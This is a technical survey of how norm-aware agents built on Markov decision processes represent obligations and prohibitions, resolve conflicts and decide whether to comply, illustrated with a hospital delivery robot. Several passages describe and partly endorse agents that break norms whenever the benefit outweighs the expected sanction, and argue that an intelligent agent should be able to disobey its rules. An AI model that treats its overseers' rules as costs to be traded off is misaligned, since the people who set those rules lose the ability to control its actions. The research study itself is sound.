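# Norms in Markov decision process agents: attaching norms to states, resolving conflicts and deciding whether to comply

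## Markov decision processes, norms and sanctions

A norm-aware agent is a robot or computer program that has a task and norms to respect while doing it. Norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions that are addressed to the agent and that it is able to violate. For example, a hospital delivery robot should bring medicine quickly but keep out of wards that staff have closed. To act well, the agent has to work out which norms currently apply, what to do when it cannot keep all of them, and whether to obey a norm when obeying has serious drawbacks.

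One way to build such an agent is to add norms to a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty that operations researchers developed in the 1950s. Four groups of researchers developed the main methods. *Prognostic normative reasoning in coalition planning* (Oh, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2011) described a software assistant that predicts a human planner's next steps and checks them for norm violations. The group extended this design in the 2013 article *Prognostic normative reasoning*. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) introduced a self-interested agent that breaks a norm whenever doing so brings a greater benefit, even after sanctions, and began a line of work that ran until 2016. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) addressed cases where no course of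 action keeps every norm, and let the agent suspend the least important ones for the shortest possible time. *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, 2018) addressed robots that face a long list of norms, and split the planning problem into small MDPs that each contain only the norms active together.

### Planning with an MDP

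An MDP is a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$ with five parts:

- $S$, the set of states in which the agent can find itself;
- $A$, the set of actions, with $A(s)$ for those available in state $s$;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the transition function, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a,s')$, the reward for that transition, negative if the transition costs something;
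- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times its amount, so a low $\gamma$ favours quick gains.

Kasenberg and Scheutz leave out the reward function $R$ because in their framework even the robot's task, keeping the rooms clean, is one of the norms.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. This makes some norms awkward to express. A rule such as "disinfect before leaving any ward you have worked in" depends on what the robot did earlier, so the designer has to include in the state whether it has worked in the current ward.

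In a hospital example small enough to work out by hand, the robot starts at the pharmacy with a delivery for the nurses' station, and a closed ward lies between the two. The short route takes 3 steps: into the ward, through its far door into a corridor, and on to the station. The long route goes around the ward and takes 7 steps. The robot receives a reward of 10 for the delivery and $-1$ for each step, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Every move succeeds, and the trip ends at the station. There are ten states: the pharmacy, the ward, the corridor, six positions along the long route, and the station. The robot's only real choice is which route to take from the pharmacy. Before any sanction, the short route has a value of $10 - 3 = 7$ and the long route has a value of $10 - 7 = 3$.

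A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t), s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An MDP may have several optimal policies, but they all share the same value function, $V^*$, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

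$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward from its best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This is useful because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it replaces a sum of infinitely many rewards with an equation about a single step. Once the agent has $V^*$, it can act greedily by taking the action that attains the maximum in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the standard way to derive an optimal policy from the values.

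The hospital values are calculated backwards from the station, where the value is 0 because no further reward is available. From the corridor, one step remains, with a reward of $-1$ for moving and $10$ for reaching the station, so the corridor is worth 9. The ward is one step further back and is worth 8. The first position on the long route, with six steps still to go, is worth 4. At the pharmacy, the robot compares $-1 + 8 = 7$ for entering the ward with $-1 + 4 = 3$ for taking the long route, so a robot without norms takes the greedy action and goes through the ward.

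The same method works when moves can fail, though the numbers change. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) uses a simulated road network for its experiments, in which a move succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. If the hospital robot moved like that, each move would take $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$ time steps on average, and the two routes would be worth about 6.97 and 2.93.

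Solving larger MDPs requires a computer. A common algorithm, value iteration, starts from arbitrary values, applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state, and repeats this until the values converge. A discount factor below 1 guarantees convergence, and *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) includes that condition in its definition of an MDP. The hospital example needs no discounting because both routes end after a few steps.

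All this assumes that the designer knows $T$ and $R$. In reinforcement learning, the underlying model is still an MDP, but the agent does not know $T$ and $R$ and improves its policy by trial and error. Much recent work on norms uses reinforcement learning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) is a doctoral thesis on learning agents under normative supervision, and AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) presents a method for learning normative behaviour.

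### Obligation, prohibition, permission and sanction

The vocabulary for norms comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. Logicians write $\mathbf{O}p$ for "$p$ is obligatory", $\mathbf{F}p$ for "$p$ is forbidden" and $\mathbf{P}p$ for "$p$ is permitted". Two equivalences, which Alcaraz lists among the usual ones, tie the three together:

$$\mathbf{F}p \leftrightarrow \mathbf{O}\neg p \qquad\qquad \mathbf{P}p \leftrightarrow \neg\mathbf{O}\neg p$$

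A prohibition on entering the ward is an obligation for the robot to stay out of it, and a permission to enter is the absence of that obligation. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues use P for prohibitions and F for permissions, which can confuse anyone who reads the papers side by side.

Several frameworks, including those of Oh and colleagues and Fagundes and colleagues, have obligations and prohibitions but no permissions. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, give the reason that a "may" does not constrain what anyone does. Permissions become useful when norms have exceptions. Suppose the hospital bans robots from the ward but permits them to enter in an emergency. On one reading, a robot that enters in an emergency still violates the ban, and the world is a little worse than the ideal. On the other, which Alcaraz adopts from the logicians Sergot and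 Prakken, the permission defeats the ban, so there is no violation. An agent that adds up the penalties for its violations may choose different routes under the two readings.

Most norms are conditional. The notation $\mathbf{F}(p \mid q)$ means "$p$ is forbidden if $q$ holds". Here $q$ is the norm's activation condition, and the norm is active whenever $q$ holds. In the hospital, $p$ is "the robot is in the ward" and $q$ is "the ward is closed". While the ward is closed, the norm is active even if the robot is in the pharmacy, but the robot violates it only by being in the ward. When the ward reopens, the norm is no longer active and anyone may take the short route.

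A sanction is a consequence for violating a norm, and it can change an MDP in three ways. A fine lowers the reward $R$. A forced change of state alters the transitions $T$. In the road network of Fagundes and colleagues (2014), for example, an agent caught driving the wrong way in a lane is both penalised and turned around. A sanction can also remove actions, as in Krishnamoorthy and colleagues' example of a driver who loses a licence after a traffic offence. The hospital could fine the robot, have a porter carry it back to the pharmacy, or stop its badge from opening doors.

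Outside planning, "sanction" often has a broader meaning. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) counts any positive, negative or neutral reaction of one agent to another as a sanction, even a show of emotion. In most MDP frameworks, a sanction is something bad for the agent, which it receives only if someone notices the violation. Not every norm needs a sanction. Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight for its importance, and the agent counts a violation as a loss even when no one is there to punish it.

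### Regimentation and enforcement

A hospital that wants to keep robots out of a closed ward can lock the door so that they cannot violate the norm. Computer scientists call this regimentation. The hospital can instead leave the door unlocked and sanction robots that go through, which is called enforcement. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe regimentation and enforcement as hard and soft constraints, respectively.

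Regimentation in an MDP means deleting actions. The designer removes the forbidden action from $A(s)$ for a prohibition, and every action except the obligatory one for an obligation. At the pharmacy, this leaves only the detour, so the robot collects 3. The robot has to decide whether to comply only under enforcement, where both actions stay available and it compares 3 with 7 minus the expected loss from the sanction. Fagundes and colleagues therefore assume that agents can break norms, although their agent also deletes actions internally for norms it does not consider breaking.

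Regimentation guarantees compliance, but Shams and colleagues argue that an agent may do better to violate a norm if compliance would put an important goal out of reach or mean breaking a more important norm. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. They argue that a designer can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. One of their examples is a robot guide dog with a norm to obey its user. The user tells it to go forward on a green pedestrian light, but a car is about to run the red light, so the dog backs away. If obedience had been hard-wired, the dog would have led its user into the road. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues also see a risk in regimenting digital environments that people share, where constraints are easy to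 impose, because people who cannot break a rule may lose basic rights and nobody can learn from their disobedience that the rule needs repair.

These arguments are persuasive for open environments, but less so where the designer can foresee the relevant cases and one violation would be a disaster. Regimentation is still used in such cases. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025), a simulated supermarket shopper watches well-behaved shoppers, infers which actions are obligatory or permitted in each state, and can then choose only from those. It commits no violations while it learns its task. But the method assumes that every action has its intended effect. If the hospital robot could skid through an open ward door, deleting the action "enter the ward" would no longer keep it out.

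### From BDI agents and deontic logic to MDPs

Much of the earlier work on norm-aware agents used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans. To pursue a goal, it commits to a plan whose conditions hold. Norms modified this process. In a 2009 system by Meneguzzi and Luck, as Winikoff and colleagues describe it, an obligation added a goal and a prohibition suppressed plans, and the agent could not choose to violate a norm. *Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) allowed deliberate violation. Its agent weighs goals, norms and sanctions together and accepts a sanction if compliance would mean giving up an important goal.

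These agents had no way to handle uncertainty. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, list three assumptions that approaches to norm compliance generally made: the environment is deterministic, the authorities detect and punish every violation, and the agents know exactly what the authorities can detect. All three fail in an ordinary hospital. An MDP removes the first assumption by giving actions probabilistic outcomes, and it can also include the probability that a violation is detected. An MDP also lets an agent look ahead. Oh and colleagues complained that existing norm management, written in classical logic, found violations only after they had happened, too late to help the user avoid them.

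Deontic logic also has difficulty with conflicting norms. In its standard form, a duty to do $p$ and a duty to do $q$ imply a duty to do both. If doing both is impossible, the agent has a duty to do the impossible, and because anything follows from a contradiction, every action becomes a duty. Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss this "normative explosion" and note that the known repairs weaken principles that logicians otherwise regard as self-evident. They instead ask what the agent can best do in its environment given its norms, which a planner can work out.

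The other motive was measurement. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2016), in *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to quantify how much an agent loses by abiding by norms. In the hospital example, the robot loses $7 - 3 = 4$ per delivery by respecting the closed ward. A logic that only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden cannot express that number. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) had earlier applied the idea to electronic contracts, so that an agent could estimate before signing a contract's expected utility and the risk of violating it. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, makes the same case with a speed limit. The fastest way from A to B ignores the limit, and an MDP can express how much longer the trip takes if the agent complies.

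BDI research has continued, and some researchers object to this arithmetic. Winikoff and colleagues observe that people weigh more than the price of a train ticket against the likely fine; they also care about being good citizens and about the embarrassment of getting caught. Their agents therefore choose by preferences over qualities such as "fast" or "sustainable", which need not reduce to one number. The objection is fair as psychology, but their own program still uses numbers, with a ticket costing 1 and the anticipated fine 1.5. They also concede that BDI platforms cannot look ahead to check whether a course of action will lead to a forbidden state. They instead forbid the action that leads there, so "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". An MDP planner does not need this workaround, because its transition function already links actions to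 the states they lead to.

Rewards alone would not have been enough either, because the robot could not tell which norm it had kept or broken. A designer could subtract 100 for every step in the ward without stating a norm, and the robot would probably behave as intended. But Scheutz and Little argue that an agent trained on rewards alone cannot reason with norms, trade them off or cite them when asked for a justification. The four frameworks therefore keep norms as explicit statements alongside the MDP, and each must connect those statements to the states in which they apply.

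## Attaching norms to planning states

A planner works with states and actions, so a norm can affect its plans only if the designer ties the norm to those states or actions. For example, the designer has to turn "Robots must stay out of the closed ward" into a test for which actions, states or sequences of states are violations. The frameworks do this in different ways, and the choice determines which norms a designer can express and sometimes whether a robot's behavior counts as a violation.

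### Norms on actions

The most direct way is to forbid or require one action in one state. Fagundes and colleagues did this in their 2010 paper, where a norm has the form

$$\text{norm}(\textit{deontic value},\ \textit{agent},\ \textit{action},\ \textit{state},\ \textit{reaction})$$

The deontic value is either "prohibition" or "obligation", and the action and state come from the agent's MDP. The reaction is the sanction, written as two tables. One table gives the actions that the agent can still take in each state, with 1 for available and 0 for unavailable. The other gives new transition probabilities. The closed-ward rule becomes

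$$\text{norm}(\text{prohibition},\ \text{robot},\ \text{enter ward},\ \text{pharmacy},\ \text{reaction})$$

If the hospital punishes the robot by cancelling its badge access to the ward, the table of actions contains the row (pharmacy, enter ward, 0) and the table of probabilities is empty. Neither table can represent a fine, so in this version a sanction harms the agent only by removing options or making its actions turn out worse, which lowers its expected utility.

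An agent violates a prohibition when it takes the named action in the named state, and violates an obligation when it takes any other action there.

The drawback is that each norm covers a single state. The ward has a second door, onto the corridor, so a complete ban needs a second norm for robots entering that way. If the state also records whether the robot is carrying medicine, the hospital needs four norms. A norm on actions also doesn't cover robots that end up in the ward without taking the forbidden action, such as one that skids in while aiming for the long route or one that is already inside when the ward closes. That is reasonable if the hospital wants to blame robots for bad choices, but if it wants to keep infections from spreading, it needs a norm against being in the ward, however the robot got there.

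### Norms as conditions on states

Oh and colleagues defined norms on states in 2011. Their example comes from a peacekeeping operation in which relief organisations need an armed escort on dangerous routes. A norm is a triple $\langle \nu, \alpha, \mu \rangle$:

- $\nu$ is the modality, $\mathbf{O}$ for an obligation or $\mathbf{F}$ for a prohibition;
- $\alpha$ is the context condition, which determines the states in which the norm is active;
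- $\mu$ is the normative condition, which the state has to meet under an obligation and must not meet under a prohibition.

After an intelligence message that regions 3, 16 and 21 are unsafe, the escort norm is

$$\iota_{\text{escort}} = \langle \mathbf{O},\ \textit{area} \in \{3, 16, 21\},\ \textit{escort} = \textit{granted} \rangle$$

A state here is a list of variables with their values. A condition holds in a state, written $s \models \alpha$, if every variable in the condition has one of the allowed values. The violation function then checks the two conditions in turn:

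$$\text{violation}(s, \langle \nu, \alpha, \mu \rangle) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \models \alpha,\ \nu = \mathbf{O} \text{ and } s \not\models \mu \\ 1 & \text{if } s \models \alpha,\ \nu = \mathbf{F} \text{ and } s \models \mu \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A convoy that has not yet arranged an escort violates the norm in area 16 but not in area 15, where the norm is not active. The escort variable has five values: initial, requested, granted, denied and alerted. If area and escort were the only variables, the norm would be active in $3 \times 5 = 15$ states and violated in 12 of them, so stating the norm in one line avoids having to list 12 forbidden states.

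*Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses almost the same structure and adds a penalty and the roles to which a norm applies. Roles let the hospital ban robots from the ward without banning nurses. The paper's example is a ban on parking in a no-parking zone between 8 am and 6 pm, with a fine of $100. The hours are the activation condition and being parked in the zone is the normative condition, so the state has to include the time of day. The paper's formula for the set of violated norms leaves out the activation check, although the text includes it. A program that used the formula alone would also fine drivers who park there at 9 pm.

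The normative MDP (NMDP) builds this kind of norm into the planning model. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) presented the NMDP with an algorithm that identifies the states in which an agent violates a norm. In their 2014 paper, Fagundes and colleagues define a norm as a tuple $\langle \delta, X, E, \sigma \rangle$. Here $\delta$ is the modality, $X \subseteq S$ is the set of states in which the norm applies, and $E \subseteq X$ is the set of target states, which the norm forbids or requires. The sanction $\sigma$ consists of a penalty for each state and a function that gives the state into which the authorities force a violator. The violating states are

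$$S^{\text{viol}} = \begin{cases} E & \text{if } \delta = \text{prohibition} \\ X \setminus E & \text{if } \delta = \text{obligation} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the hospital's state also records whether the ward is open or closed, so the ten positions become 20 states. For the closed-ward norm, $X$ contains the ten states in which the ward is closed, and $E$ contains only the one in which the robot is in the ward. The designer could also write the norm as an obligation to be elsewhere, with the other nine closed-ward states as $E$. Then $X \setminus E$ contains the same single violating state, as the equivalence between $\mathbf{F}p$ and $\mathbf{O}\neg p$ requires. To mark violations, a program goes through the states once and, for each norm, checks whether the state is in $X$ and then whether it is in $E$.

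Designers do not have to list the sets by hand. The norms for the simulated road network follow a template in which conditions stand for sets of states:

$$\langle \text{obligation},\ \textit{lane} = x,\ \textit{direction} = y,\ \langle \text{penalty},\ \textit{direction} := y \rangle \rangle$$

An agent in lane $x$ that faces any direction other than $y$ is in a violating state. The penalty is 1.0 reward units in the template but 0.1 in the surrounding text. In the 2016 article, Fagundes and colleagues similarly describe the norms of an NMDP as penalties on states and conditions on which states are accessible.

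Norms on states cover the skidding robot and the robot that is inside when the ward closes, but they can also lead to sanctions for bad luck. Li and colleagues describe a driver who may be sanctioned for stopping in a forbidden spot even when traffic forced the stop. Norms on states also change how violations add up. A robot that waits in the closed ward for three steps violates a norm on states three times and risks three sanctions, whereas under a norm on the action of entering it commits one violation. Counting every step is probably right for infection control, but a designer of a ticket barrier would rather count each entry once.

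### The eight-part norm

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues define a norm as a tuple $\langle \nu, \Sigma, \varphi_n, \varphi_a, \varphi_d, \sigma, \delta, \pi \rangle$, which combines conditions on states with administrative details about who issued the norm and how much it matters. The table gives the meaning of each part and its value for the closed ward, using the usual letters for the modality.

| Part | Meaning | Closed-ward norm |
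|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | modality: $\mathbf{O}$, $\mathbf{F}$ or $\mathbf{P}$ | $\mathbf{F}$ |
| $\Sigma$ | states to which the norm applies | every state on the hospital floor |
| $\varphi_n$ | normative context: what the norm forbids, requires or permits | location(robot, ward) |
| $\varphi_a$ | activation condition | closed(ward) |
| $\varphi_d$ | deactivation condition | open(ward) |
| $\sigma$ | sanction: a penalty and a constraint on later actions | a fine of 10 and no badge access to the ward |
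| $\delta$ | authority that issued the norm | hospital management |
| $\pi$ | priority, with 1 the highest | 2 |

The letters $\delta$ and $\pi$ are easy to misread, since $\delta$ is the modality in an NMDP and $\pi$ usually stands for a policy. The authority and the priority do not affect which states count as violations. The priority matters when two norms conflict. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues note that a designer can leave out parts that a domain does not need. Their penalty depends on the action and the states before and after it, so they can penalize the robot for entering the ward without penalizing it again for each step inside.

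The normative context is a logical formula, and a small error in it can disable a norm. One of the paper's examples is a ban on a robot being in the bedroom or the bathroom, but its formula joins the two locations with "and" instead of "or". Taken literally, it forbids only being in both rooms at once, which is impossible.

A norm with separate activation and deactivation conditions can outlast the event that triggered it. Suppose a fire alarm activates a ban on using the lifts, and only an all-clear message ends the ban. If the alarm stops before the message arrives, neither condition holds, but the ban is still in force. The planner therefore needs a variable for the norm's status as well as variables for the alarm and the message. A designer may not know all the contexts in which a norm applies, and Krishnamoorthy later used decision trees to model them.

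### Norms that depend on history

The lift ban requires the agent to remember one fact. Other rules, such as "After leaving the isolation room, wash before entering any other room," depend on the order of several events.

A ten-room hospital wing, for example, has an isolation room, a hallway, a washroom and seven ordinary rooms, and every door opens onto the hallway. A rule that the robot must wash after leaving the isolation room before it enters other rooms has to exempt the hallway and the washroom, because otherwise the robot could not reach the water. When the robot is in the hallway and about to enter the pharmacy, one of the ordinary rooms, it may go in if it has just come from the kitchen, but not if it has come from the isolation room without washing. The state, "in the hallway", and the action are the same in both cases, so no set of forbidden states or actions can distinguish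 them. The cases differ only in what the robot did earlier.

The solution is to give the planner a small memory in the form of a finite automaton, a device with a few internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Three states are enough for the washing rule. The automaton starts in "clean", and each time the robot arrives in a room, it moves as follows:

| Current state | Isolation room | Hallway | Washroom | Ordinary room |
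|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | must wash | clean | clean | clean |
| must wash | must wash | must wash | clean | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The designer then combines the automaton with the MDP. In the product MDP, each state is a pair $(s, q)$ of a room $s$ and an automaton state $q$. The actions stay the same, and the transition function becomes

$$T^{\times}((s,q), a, (s',q')) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

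Here $L(s')$ is the label of the new room, the set of relevant facts that are true there, and $\delta$ is the rule in the table. The automaton adds no uncertainty. If a move from the hallway to the pharmacy succeeds with probability 0.99, a robot at (hallway, must wash) gets to (pharmacy, violated) with probability 0.99 and stays at (hallway, must wash) with probability 0.01. In the product, the two robots in the hallway are in different states, so the planner can give them different actions. The Markov assumption holds again because the pair contains everything about the past that the rule needs.

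Ten rooms and three automaton states make 30 product states. Nine of these never occur. For instance, the robot cannot be in the washroom and still have to wash, because arriving there makes it clean. That leaves 21 states, a modest increase for one norm, but each further norm of this kind multiplies the total by three. Five norms give $10 \times 3^5 = 2{,}430$ states and ten give 590,490, before removing any that never occur.

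### From temporal logic to a policy

Drawing automata by hand is slow and invites mistakes. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, lets a designer write the rule as a formula and leave the automaton to a program. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, an infinite sequence of states. It combines ordinary statements with four operators:

- $\bigcirc \varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next step;
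- $\Diamond \varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step;
- $\Box \varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step;
- $\varphi\ \mathcal{U}\ \psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

Kasenberg and Scheutz write X, F and G for next, eventually and always, but the symbols keep F free for "forbidden". The washing rule is

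$$\Box\,(\textit{isolation} \rightarrow (\neg \textit{ordinary}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \textit{wash}))$$

In words, whenever the robot is in the isolation room, it stays out of ordinary rooms until it washes.

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm as a pair $\langle w, \varphi \rangle$ of a positive weight and an LTL formula. There is no symbol for "obligatory", because they treat every formula as something the agent ought to make true. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms:

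| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | $\Box\, \textit{roomsClean}$ | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | $\Box\, \neg \textit{robotDamaged}$ | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | $\forall x.\ \Box(\textit{human}(x) \rightarrow \neg \textit{injured}(x))$ | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | $\forall h.\ \Box(\textit{human}(h) \rightarrow (\neg \textit{talk}\ \mathcal{U}\ \neg \textit{talking}(h)))$ | 5 |

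These norms hardly need temporal logic. The first three forbid individual states, and a designer could express the point of the fourth as "never talk while someone is talking", which also concerns one moment at a time. The "until" in the fourth formula also requires the person to stop talking eventually, which is not the robot's responsibility. The washing rule makes more use of temporal logic.

Kasenberg and Scheutz plan with such formulas using a method from robot control. The method, presented in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011), computes the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. It has four steps.

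A program converts the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton has states and transitions like those in the washing table, plus a list of pairs $(\text{Fin}_i, \text{Inf}_i)$ of sets of its states. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in $\text{Fin}_i$ only finitely often and some state in $\text{Inf}_i$ infinitely often. This condition is needed because a run has no last step at which to check the result. The washing rule needs only one pair, with $\text{Fin} = \{\text{violated}\}$ and $\text{Inf} = \{\text{clean}\}$. A robot that leaves the isolation room and then stands in the hallway forever does not satisfy the formula, because it never becomes clean again.

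The designer may not want that. A "weak until" does not require the washing to happen, so standing in the hallway would count as compliance. The three automaton states and their transitions stay the same, and only Inf changes, to $\{\text{clean}, \text{must wash}\}$.

**Build the product MDP.** This step is the one already described, with the Rabin automaton as the memory.

**Finding the accepting end components.** An end component is a set of product states, with a set of allowed actions in each, such that an agent using only those actions can stay in the set forever and travel from any state in it to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. The 21 states of the hospital wing form two end components. One consists of the ten states with "violated", which the robot can never leave. The other consists of the remaining 11 states,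 provided that the robot never goes from (hallway, must wash) into an ordinary room. This second component is accepting. Once inside it, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it uses every allowed action infinitely often. Ding and colleagues ensure this by having the agent take the actions in rotation, and Kasenberg and Scheutz by giving each action a probability above zero.

**Maximise the chance of getting there.** The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let $x_p$ be that probability from product state $p$. It is 1 inside an accepting component and 0 in any state from which the agent cannot reach one. For the other states, Ding and colleagues solve a linear program:

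$$\min \sum_p x_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_p \le 1, \quad x_p \ge \sum_{t} T^{\times}(p, a, t)\, x_t \ \text{ for every available action } a$$

In each state, the best action is one that makes the inequality an equality. The resulting equation resembles the Bellman equation, with probabilities of success in place of rewards.

Suppose that the floor is wet, so a robot heading from the hallway to the washroom arrives with probability 0.95 and slides into the pharmacy with probability 0.05. All other moves succeed. Visiting the isolation room now always carries a risk of violation, so the accepting component shrinks to the nine states in which the robot is clean, one each for the hallway, the washroom and the seven ordinary rooms. A robot that starts in the isolation room has to cross the hallway, and its best chance of satisfying the formula is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 =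 0.95$. With the weak until, its best chance would be 1, because it could comply by moving back and forth between the isolation room and the hallway for ever, never going to the washroom.

The policy also depends on what the designer leaves out of the formula. Once the robot has washed, it will never go back into the isolation room, because the washing rule doesn't require it to. Ding and colleagues therefore put the task into the formula as well. In their case study, a robot repeatedly picks up a surveillance order that sends it to one of two regions, and it may not pick up another until it has observed an event there. In one region it observes the event on every visit, and in the other with probability 0.8, so it may have to return several times. The MDP has only 15 states, but the mission automaton has 52, so their product has 780.

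In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic facts in the formula. Ding and colleagues report that automata are usually much smaller, and that the rest of the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the product. The method assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses the same labelled MDPs and Rabin automata with a learning method.

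A more serious difficulty is that satisfaction is all or nothing. Suppose the hospital adds a duty to visit the isolation room again and again, $\Box \Diamond \textit{isolation}$. On the wet floor, each visit carries a 5 percent risk of a violation, so a robot that keeps visiting will eventually break the rule. The probability of satisfying both formulas is therefore zero under every policy, and a careful robot counts as no better than one that never washes. Kasenberg and Scheutz found the same problem in a domain where a person keeps making messes and no robot can keep the rooms clean at every moment. They solve it by letting the agent suspend a norm for one step, which incurs a penalty. The plain product MDP does not allow this.

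### Safety constraints and legal norms

Critics of temporal logic doubt that an LTL formula can represent a norm at all. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, points out that an agent can violate a norm without making anything inconsistent, and that legal systems often let a violator make amends. The argument centres on a fictional privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
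2. Destroying illegally collected information before reading it excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses collecting it, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was still illegal.

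Governatori tries to derive this verdict in LTL. The natural translation of "forbidden" is "never happens", or $\Box \neg p$. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "permitted" becomes $\neg \Box \neg p$, which is equivalent to $\Diamond p$, "happens eventually". Section 3 then becomes "if personal information is never collected, medical information is never collected". The company did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the company does with medical information. The company's course of action breaks the law but satisfies all the formulas.

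Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. A permitted action may never happen, so "eventually" was the wrong operator. They do not translate the norms one by one, but describe the runs that comply. Let $A$ stand for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it, $C$ for having a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information. Then every run falls into exactly one of three classes:

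- fully compliant: $\Box\,(C \vee (\neg C \wedge \neg A \wedge \neg D))$;
- compliant after making amends: $\Diamond(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \Box(\neg C \wedge A \rightarrow \Diamond B) \wedge \Box(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$;
- violating: $\Diamond(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg \Diamond B)))$.

The company's conduct falls into the violating class because it collected medical information without a court order.

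This answers the example, but someone must still work out which runs comply. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) attributes the dispute to different views of what it means to represent a norm. Governatori holds that a norm should be expressible as a rule, while Alechina and colleagues consider it enough to describe the behaviour that complies with it.

Neufeld proves that no LTL operator can express "it is obligatory that $p$ if $q$" so that the formula is true of a run exactly when the run complies with the norm. Suppose there were such an operator, and take a run that complies with some obligation. The formula for the obligation is true of that run. The negation of the obligation is a permission, which no run can violate, so the run complies with that too. The negated formula would then also have to be true of the run, which is a contradiction.

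A designer can still describe compliant behaviour. For a single obligation, the formula is $\Box(q \rightarrow p)$, so the closed-ward rule becomes $\Box(\textit{closed} \rightarrow \neg \textit{ward})$. The designer can build exceptions into the condition. If robots may enter in an emergency, "closed" becomes "closed and no emergency". Doing this by hand for a whole traffic code would be tedious and prone to error, so Neufeld automates it. The norms stay in a deontic logic that handles exceptions and priorities. A program goes through every combination of basic facts and uses a theorem prover to check whether it leaves an obligation unfulfilled. If so, the program adds the combination to a list of bad states, and the final formula requires the agent to avoid every state on the list.

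In one example, the norm is to save electricity when a room is empty, and under a further rule, turning the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two basic facts, whether the lights are on and whether the room is empty, give four combinations. Only "lights on, room empty" is bad, so the result is $\Box \neg(\textit{on} \wedge \textit{empty})$. This method marks violating states as the NMDP does, using a logic to determine which ones. The running time grows exponentially with the number of facts, but the program has to run only once, before training.

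The method has trouble with actions because its formulas describe only states. Neufeld's example is a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. If the designer represents honking by its usual effect, which is that the other car stops swerving, a driver who honks without effect seems to have broken the rule, while one who does nothing as the other car corrects itself seems to have obeyed it. A designer could avoid this by recording the last action in the state, but this would increase the number of states.

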